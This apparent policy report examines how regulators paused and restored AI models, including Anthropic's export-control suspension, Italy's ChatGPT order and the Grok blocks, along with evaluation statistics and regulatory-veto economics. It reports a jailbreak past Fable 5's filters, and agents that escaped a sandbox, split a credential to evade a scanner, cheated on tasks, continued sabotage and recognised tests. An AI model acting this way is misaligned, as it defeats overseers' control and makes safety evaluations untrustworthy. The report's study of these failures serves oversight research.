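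Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, with support from some Republicans, but considers the scope and timing uncertain while Trump is president.

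## Cases in which a government stopped a model and later let it return

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of AI models, his administration told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models. Anthropic took both offline that night, and the public version didn't return until July. This is the closest the United States has come to a redeployment under government control.

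Other governments had stopped AI services before. Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023, and in January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. The reasons differed. Italy objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, Indonesia and Malaysia objected to illegal images, and the American government was worried about a dangerous capability, hacking. None acted because of a dangerous disposition, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to overstep.

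| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Published reasons | Interruption | Basis for return | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US | A way around the filters on a model with strong hacking skills | Commerce Secretary, directed by the president | None in detail | 19 days for Fable 5 | A new filter, government tests and promises | Reporting duties, and controls can return |
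| GPT-5.6, US | Concern about cyber capabilities, no published fault | OpenAI, at the government's request | None in detail | 13 days of limited release | Private talks | None published |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data protection | Data protection authority | Yes | About four weeks | Published list of measures | Further deadlines, then a fine |
| Grok, Malaysia | Illegal sexual images | Communications regulator | Yes | 12 days | New limits on the tool | Continued monitoring |
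| Grok, Indonesia | Illegal sexual images | Communications ministry | Yes | 22 days | Written commitments | Continued monitoring, and the block can return |

### The warning from Amazon

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that pass requests about hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

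Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. However, Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

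CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month, so the public doesn't know what CAISI found.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. The formal letter arrived at 5:21pm, and both models were offline by 10pm.

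The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks says that Amodei refused to act and that the administration issued the order reluctantly. Four members of Congress from both parties later asked the Commerce Department when it had first raised its concerns and whether it had given Anthropic the facts behind them.

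### An export licence used as a recall

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, acting at Trump's direction according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). He used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it:

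- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows a licence requirement when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The letter's licence requirement covered foreign users in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. The letter did not formally ban Americans from using the models, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. A US official told Axios that when Amodei told Lutnick the letter effectively meant taking the models down, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

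The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce had long treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export, and Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The bill suggests that Commerce didn't already have that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case after the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the lawsuit didn't settle whether Commerce could issue such an order again.

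### How strong the evidence was

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. Cybersecurity experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. If they are right, an attacker would have gained very little from the bypass.

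The government may still have been right to worry, because a bypass that exposes an easy task may be a clue that a similar one would expose a harder task. Anthropic says it deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and that Amazon got only requests of this kind through. Testing that claim would require trying the same technique on tasks that really are dangerous. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but the government didn't publish the results.

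The government did not publish its reasons. Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic said that by the time it shut the models down, it had received only verbal evidence from the government.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more organisations access to an earlier Mythos model, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. If such distrust was part of the reason for the order, a better filter could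 not have fully resolved it.

### What Anthropic changed and who let the models return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already resolved the issue, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them.

The testers rejected a developer's claim that it had fixed the fault, which is the best sign that government testing improved the outcome. However, this comes from only one official's account. Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in the decision to stop the models, and reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Both accounts could be true if CAISI's staff judged the filters and politicians decided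 when to end the dispute.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick waived the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place but didn't publicly explain what made them appropriate. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

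Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring about Fable 5, but because the judgement covers both sets of safeguards, it can't explain why the model was unacceptable on 12 June and acceptable on 30 June. The only measured change that Anthropic describes is the result against one technique, which the company knew in advance and trained the classifier to stop. A fairer test of the fix would have included techniques that Anthropic hadn't seen. CAISI may have run such a test, but there is no public report.

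The conditions for return were mostly promises about future conduct. According to a letter seen by Reuters and described in Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

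The promise about future models goes well beyond repairing a filter. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time and had strong reasons to agree to almost anything that got its best model back on sale.

### Eighteen days or nineteen

Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records the export-control order as in force on 12 June and revoked on 30 June, 18 days later. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. Axios's "20-day showdown" probably counts both the first and last days. Organisations on the approved list for Mythos 5 waited about two weeks.

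### Scoring the next jailbreak

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed criteria are how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

The Amazon technique shows why such a scale would be useful and where people could still disagree about the result. On Anthropic's account, the technique would score low on the first two criteria, because it exposed a narrow ability that weaker models share. It might score higher on effort, since Anthropic described it as little more than asking the model to review some code and fix its flaws. Someone would have to decide how to weight the criteria. The draft also sets no score at which a model should be withdrawn or may return.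 It covers only people bypassing safeguards, so it wouldn't apply to a model that oversteps without anyone trying to make it.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work with the testers. These commitments are useful for the next model, but Anthropic calls the industry standard it wants to build "voluntary".

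### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do and, at the government's request, first released it only to a small group of partners. That release came on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to approved users. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" towards broader availability, in a statement that Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company. General release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026).

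No public document shows that the law compelled this delay. Mayer Brown describes the government's action toward OpenAI as a request and its action toward Anthropic as a directive. According to De Mooy, the wider process rests only on government pressure and has no legal basis. But OpenAI received the request while its main rival's best models were offline under an order that threatened criminal penalties, so it could see what might happen if it refused. "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal," Altman wrote on the day of the limited release.

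The GPT-5.6 case was a delayed launch rather than a return to service. The government hadn't announced a specific fault in the model, so there was no known repair to check, and neither side published the criteria for general release. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The most visible outside evidence about the model therefore came from a British institute, while American officials decided when they were satisfied with it.

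### Italy's published conditions for ChatGPT

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. The order followed a data breach on 20 March that had exposed some users' conversations and payment details. The Garante also wrote that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages even though its terms excluded children under 13. It further objected that ChatGPT produced inaccurate information about people.

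On 11 April the Garante published a list of requirements for OpenAI, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a clear privacy notice, rely on consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis, and give people ways to object to the use of their data and to correct or erase false information. It had to add an age gate when the service reopened. It also had to submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May and put it into effect by 30 September.

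ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had published a fuller notice, created a form for objecting to training and asked Italian users to confirm their age. OpenAI did not fully meet one condition because, it said, it could erase information that people considered inaccurate but had no technical means of correcting it at the time. The Garante accepted the return anyway and continued its investigation. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a public information campaign. OpenAI said it would appeal.

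The Garante's procedure was much better than the American one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called on Commerce to explain the threat and the steps that would alleviate it. The Garante had done roughly that within two weeks, so OpenAI knew what it had to change and outsiders could see whether it had done so.

But the Garante had the easier task, because an official can read a privacy notice and try an objection form. OpenAI couldn't fully satisfy one condition, the correction of false statements about people, which came closest to changing how the model behaved.

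### Grok's return in Malaysia and Indonesia

Users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity that day. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it the next day. The regulator had sent X two notices earlier that month and said the company's replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse and did not address the risks in the tool's design.

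X then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and would restrict image generation in places where the law forbade it. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, saying that X had put the required safeguards in place and that monitoring would continue. Indonesia restored access on 1 February on the basis of written commitments from X, and warned that it could block Grok again if the company broke them.

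These cases are closer than Italy's to redeployment after harmful behaviour, because Grok was blocked for what it produced. They also show the risk of letting a model return quickly. In late January, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain were still getting sexualised images from Grok, even after telling it that the people pictured had not consented. This shows that a regulator should do its own tests before relying on the company's description of a fix, though it doesn't prove that the restrictions had failed in Malaysia or Indonesia, where different limits may have applied.

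Grok was also following its users' instructions. It refused too few requests, and a company can often reduce that problem by blocking a type of request or switching off a feature. Those measures would not have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, which didn't depend on a forbidden request.

### What a regulator could check before a return

A government with legal authority, or even a disputed claim to it, can evidently stop a service long before an investigation into what went wrong is finished. Anthropic's models were offline within five hours of Lutnick's letter, and Malaysia blocked Grok about a week after its first notice to X.

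Deciding when the service should return is much harder, and the difficulty depends on the fault. Officials can ask Grok for an illegal picture and check the result. They can attack Fable 5's filters with known and new techniques, though failing to break them doesn't prove that nobody else will. For a model withdrawn because it deceived its developer, they would need to find out how it behaves when it doesn't believe it is being tested, which none of these governments had to do.

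A regulator could copy Italy and publish a list of conditions for such a model. It could also set a date, name the official who decides, and require another check a few months after the model returns. The most important condition would be evidence that the model no longer deceives people, but neither the Italian list nor Lutnick's letters include a test for that.

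## How much evidence an approval needs, and what tests can supply

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company paused, repaired and returned to use. Only OpenAI's staff had access to it, but it is a closer example of redeployment after bad behaviour than any of the government cases. The model could work alone for very long periods. In one experiment it was told to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted on GitHub. In another task, a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential into two pieces that the scanner didn't recognise. OpenAI's existing tests had missed these kinds of failure.

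OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then gave staff limited access again.

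An outside evaluator who had to approve a return like this would need to establish four things:

1. The original behaviour can be reproduced in the old model.
2. The fix removes it under the same conditions.
3. No related behaviour has appeared.
4. The result holds outside the test, when the model is doing real work.

### Reproducing the fault and checking the fix

OpenAI warns that its replays may not produce the same misbehaviour every time, because models behave partly at random and engineers can't rebuild the original environment perfectly. A clean replay therefore shows little unless the evaluator knows how often the unrepaired model fails in the same replay. Suppose the old model overstepped in 6 of every 100 runs. It would get through 20 runs without a failure 29% of the time, so 20 clean runs of the repaired model would be weak evidence of a fix. It would get through 50 runs only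 about 5% of the time. The developer has to keep the old model and its tools so that the evaluator can compare the two models.

The evaluator also has to say what kind of fix it is approving. OpenAI's replay tested whether the safeguards caught misaligned actions, and the model was evidently still attempting some. Catching them may be enough to return the model to service, but the approval should then last only as long as the monitor stays on.

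Related behaviours are harder to check, because the evaluator doesn't know what to look for. A model trained not to split credentials might find another way past the scanner, or stop mentioning what it is doing. METR (2026) raised a version of this problem in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but did so fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because it might have learned to evade detection. This complicates redeployment, because a developer will offer a fall in visible faults as proof of a repair. METR thinks traditional pre-release testing can't settle the question and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

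### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the repaired model fails with probability *p* on each task, and an evaluator runs *n* independent tasks. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and:

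*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The last column assumes customers give the model 10 million tasks a day.

| Independent runs with no failures | Upper bound on failure rate | Daily failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but an evaluator who has only a clean result can't know how far. Ten thousand failures a day might be tolerable if they were clumsy summaries of finished work, but not if they were attacks on other people's computers.

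Requiring 3,000 clean runs would also exclude some models that should pass. A model that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a failure rate one-tenth of the 0.1% limit, but it would have about a one in four chance of failing at least once during the test.

### Repeated prompts and changed conditions

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the model will do after approval. Real tests usually satisfy neither assumption.

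For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations, using about 770 starting instructions three times each. If an audit of this size found no failures and every run was independent, the bound would be 0.125%. But if the three repeats always came out the same way, the audit would contain only about 770 independent results, and the bound would be 0.39%. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,400 runs count as 1,200 independent runs, and the bound is 0.25%.

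This correction deals only with the repeats. The 770 instructions may also resemble one another because the same team thought of them. Anthropic acknowledges that testing on this scale is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

Changed conditions are a bigger problem because running more tests doesn't help. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs with GPT-6 Astra support an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of misbehavior, but only for falsifying labels in one simulated project after the prompt had explained the harm. In a small pilot where Opus 4.6 operated ordinary desktop programs, Anthropic found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. In one case the model put instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet.

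UK AISI found a similar gap when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research. None of the models began sabotage unprompted. When they were given work in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. An evaluator who ran only the unprompted test would have found no sabotage by any of the three.

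### Experiments on evaluation awareness

Moving from a test to real use changes a model's conditions, and the model may detect the change. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from evaluations. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

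*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 with the questions that worked best for each model. The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed-source families. The scores may partly reflect something other than recognition of tests, because which model wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

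A model that can spot a test when asked may not mention it unprompted. In UK AISI's testing, published in Anthropic's system card, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI asked the models about single interactions, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5%.

Researchers have therefore tried to detect awareness inside the model. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models, whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. A simple mathematical probe of each model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. However, the probe's results correlated only weakly with what the models wrote about being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's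 outputs showed no sign of awareness.

It's hard to check whether such a probe is right about a particular prompt, because nobody knows the correct answer. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create a known answer in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add a section sign (§) to its response whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of detection methods, including ten probes, without supplying the meaning of the sign. None of the methods reliably detected the recognition, even though the model was relying on fairly obvious cues.

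The model had mostly learned to use the section sign on exam questions, so the sign was an imperfect marker of safety tests. When a prompt reminded the model which family it belonged to, the sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It also appeared in 14.8% of ordinary user conversations.

Anthropic has had slightly more success with a different method, which translates a model's internal activity into text. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the method put Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. The method also gave a reading of 4% on real conversations, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

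### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The evidence on this is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic suppressed some of the internal features that had become stronger in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during alignment training. When Anthropic suppressed features for fake or suspicious content, the model talked about being tested much less and misbehaved more, which suggests that its suspicion had been improving its scores. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* recounts a similar finding from 2026 by researchers at UK AISI and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. They found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

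But in a 2026 experiment summarised by Donnelly and colleagues, Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about being tested into models' reasoning or removed them, and the answers changed very little. Differences in what models think a test is for may explain some of the disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its abilities than when it suspected a test of its limits. The average effect of both kinds of suspicion could be close to zero. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, although its detailed analysis of behaviour used a single model.

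An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness. Awareness may even make a model behave worse in a test, since GPT-6 Astra might have attacked outside targets in UK AISI's simulation partly because it thought they were fake. For a repaired model, the evaluator would have to vary how realistic the test looks and see whether the failure rate changes.

### What Apollo said about Claude Opus 4.6

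People often cite Apollo's assessment of Opus 4.6 as a case in which evaluation awareness prevented a reliable assessment. Heidari and colleagues, for example, write that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model because the model's awareness of being tested made the evaluations unreliable. The statement Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's system card is a little more complicated.

Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. In preliminary testing, it found no "egregious misalignment", but the model made many remarks about being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. According to the statement, the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

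Apollo neither cleared the model nor found a problem with it. Nor did Apollo show that the model was impossible to test, since it thought better experiments might have told it more. UK AISI, which had three working days, did report results, but warned that the model might behave differently when a real opportunity for sabotage arose. In a March review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It still wanted a deeper investigation of evaluation awareness.

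### One scoring choice, three results

Even with plenty of runs, evaluators must decide what counts as a failure. In its June report, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

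| How METR treats a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same testing. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. If a law had set a threshold at 48 hours, the model would have been under it by METR's standard method and over it by the other two.

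Tests of a repaired model involve similar choices. One incident that OpenAI called low in severity was a command that would have tried to shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. Whether the model passed that run depends on whether the test counts attempts as failures or only actual harm. The evaluator needs to settle such questions before testing begins, because afterwards everyone will know which answer lets the model through.

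### Are the tests good enough for a legal gate?

One objection to binding sign-off is that the science of AI evaluation is too immature to carry legal force. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluating systems of several interacting models is "a mess". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to make results informative outside the settings that produced them. Binding sign-off based on such tests could block a model because of a scoring convention, or approve one that passed because it recognised that it was being tested.

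The usual reply is that developers rely on the same uncertain tests when they decide for themselves whether to release a model. If a regulator can't conclude from 3,000 clean runs that a model is safe, neither can OpenAI. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence available about a model's safety. Mallen himself thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

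The reply is right that tests written into law can go out of date and that a fixed pass mark gives the developer something to train against. These are good reasons to keep particular tests and scores out of the statute, but weaker reasons to leave the decision with the developer, because an outside evaluator could weigh the replays, the new tests and the records of internal use together, much as OpenAI did.

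### Staged release, monitoring and expiring approval

If no test before release can supply enough evidence, an approval could cover only a limited release at first. Suppose a repaired model returns to a small group of customers who give it 10,000 tasks a day. After 30 days without a failure, the 300,000 tasks would support an upper bound of 0.001% on the failure rate, or 100 failures a day at full scale. The evidence would also come from real work. But the bound holds only if the monitor catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles.

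The first customers also need to resemble the later ones. Executive Order 14409 has a kind of staged access, in which trusted partners get a model first, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that it has no public criteria for choosing them. Security teams at large companies might never give a model the vague instructions under which it oversteps.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. The objection is serious when one failure could be catastrophic. It is weaker for a fault like misreporting finished work, if the first users know about the fault and the developer can withdraw the model quickly.

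Monitoring has to continue after full release, because customers will find uses that nobody tested. Repeating the original tests every month would help detect a change in the model but wouldn't solve evaluation awareness, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". Records of real use are better evidence, if the evaluator can see them.

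An approval could also expire after 90 days, after a set number of tasks, or when the developer retrains the model or weakens its safeguards. By then, many customers would depend on the model, and the evaluator would be under pressure to renew. The renewal review should therefore start well before the deadline, and the developer should have to hand over the monitor's records and report every serious incident since the model's return.

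## When a veto gives better decisions than advice

Tests can rarely show that a repaired model is no longer dangerous, so someone has to decide how much risk to accept. A veto changes the outcome only if the developer and the outside body would accept different levels of risk, and it helps only if the level the outside body would accept is better for the public.

### A model of the decision

Let *q* be the probability that a model is dangerous, given everything the testers have found. Deploying a safe model brings a benefit *b*, deploying a dangerous one does a net harm *h*, and keeping the model off the market brings nothing. The expected value of deployment is:

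(1 − *q*)*b* − *qh*

This is positive when *q* is below *b*/(*b* + *h*).

In this example, which uses invented numbers, *b* is 1 throughout and a dangerous model would do society 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. Society should then deploy a model only if *q* is below 1%. The developer would lose customers after an accident and might have to pay damages, but most of the harm would fall on other people. If the developer's own share of the harm is 9, its limit for *q* is 10%.

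The developer and society agree about any AI model with *q* below 1% or above 10%, so a veto can help only between those limits. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find the same pattern in a more elaborate economic model. Both the developer and society want to release the system when the harm turns out to be small, neither does when it is large, and only the developer does when it is in between.

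Suppose a developer has withdrawn a model and retrained it, and that repairs like this fail 20% of the time. Dangerous models pass the test 10% of the time and safe ones 95%. Out of 1,000 retrained models, 200 are still dangerous, and 20 of those pass. The other 800 are safe, and 760 of those pass. So 20 of the 780 models that pass are dangerous, and *q* after a pass is about 2.6%.

The developer deploys, although waiting for better evidence would be better for society. Across the 1,000 models, deployment brings society a benefit of 760 and a harm of 1,980, for a net loss of 1,220. By their own accounting, the developers have a net gain of 580.

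Waiting is worthwhile if it produces a second, independent test with the same error rates. Two dangerous models would pass both tests, along with 722 safe ones. This lowers *q* to 0.28%, and society gains 524 from deployment.

The answer changes a good deal with the quality of the test:

| Dangerous models that pass each test | *q* after one pass | Who would deploy | *q* after two passes | Who would deploy |
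|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | Developer | 0.28% | Developer and society |
| 30% | 7.3% | Developer | 2.4% | Developer |
| 50% | 11.6% | Neither | 6.5% | Developer |

If dangerous models pass 30% of the time, developers still deploy after one pass, and society's loss grows from 1,220 to 5,180. At 50%, *q* after one pass exceeds the developer's own limit, so the developer holds back voluntarily and a veto adds nothing. A veto is therefore most valuable when the test lets many dangerous models through but is still accurate enough that developers deploy after one pass.

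All of this assumes that people know how accurate the test is. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a game in which a misaligned AI gets what it wants only if the evaluator deploys it. If such an AI can tell a test from real use, its best move is to behave well in the test. Evaluators might then believe that dangerous models pass 10% of the time when the true figure is 50%. After two passes, they would put *q* at 0.28% when it was really 6.5%, and even an agency whose limit matched society's would approve the model. A veto can correct for the developer's incentives but not for a mistake the agency shares. The second test may also add little information, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next.

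### An agency that fears accidents more than delay

An agency's incentives can be wrong too. Suppose the agency acts as if *h* were 999, because the press and Congress would blame it much more for an accident than for a delay. Its limit is then 0.1%, so it still refuses the model after two passes, and society loses the 524 it would have gained.

Passing a third independent test would bring *q* down to about 0.03% and satisfy the agency. If that test were quick and cheap, requiring it would do no harm and might be worthwhile, because it would catch most of the remaining dangerous models. The extra caution does harm mainly when a third test would take months or no such test exists.

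The agency's caution does more harm when there is little reason to suspect a model before testing. If only 20 of 1,000 routine updates are dangerous, the original test passes 2 dangerous models and 931 safe ones, so *q* is 0.21%. Deploying the models that pass would benefit both the developer and society, but the agency refuses, and society loses 733.

After a single test, the agency's veto reduces society's losses by 1,220 for every 1,000 repaired models and increases them by 733 for every 1,000 routine updates. If the agency had to review both, its veto would do more good than harm only if repaired models made up at least three-eighths of its cases. The agency would do better to keep the veto for redeployment and give advice on routine updates. The exact fraction depends on invented numbers, but the reason for treating the two differently holds without them: a model that has already crossed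 a red line starts with a higher chance of being dangerous.

People disagree about how cautious real regulators are. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) recounts Milton Friedman's view that regulators worry only about wrong approvals, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's reply that patient groups have made wrong refusals of drugs more visible, so regulators now face consequences for those too. AI companies and their customers would be at least as loud as patient groups, and an agency under pressure from them might have a limit closer to the developer's.

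Malladi also shows why an agency might choose something between yes and no. His regulator can't estimate *q* and expects critics to judge it once everybody knows whether the product was good, so it minimizes its worst possible error. With society's numbers from the example, releasing a dangerous model to a share *y* of the market would be an error of size 99*y*, and withholding a safe one from the rest would be an error of size 1 − *y*. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *y* = 1%. An agency that followed this rule would allow a very small release even if it expected to learn nothing from it. Such a release would mainly protect the agency, though it might look like the staged approval of a repaired model.

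### How far the drug comparison goes

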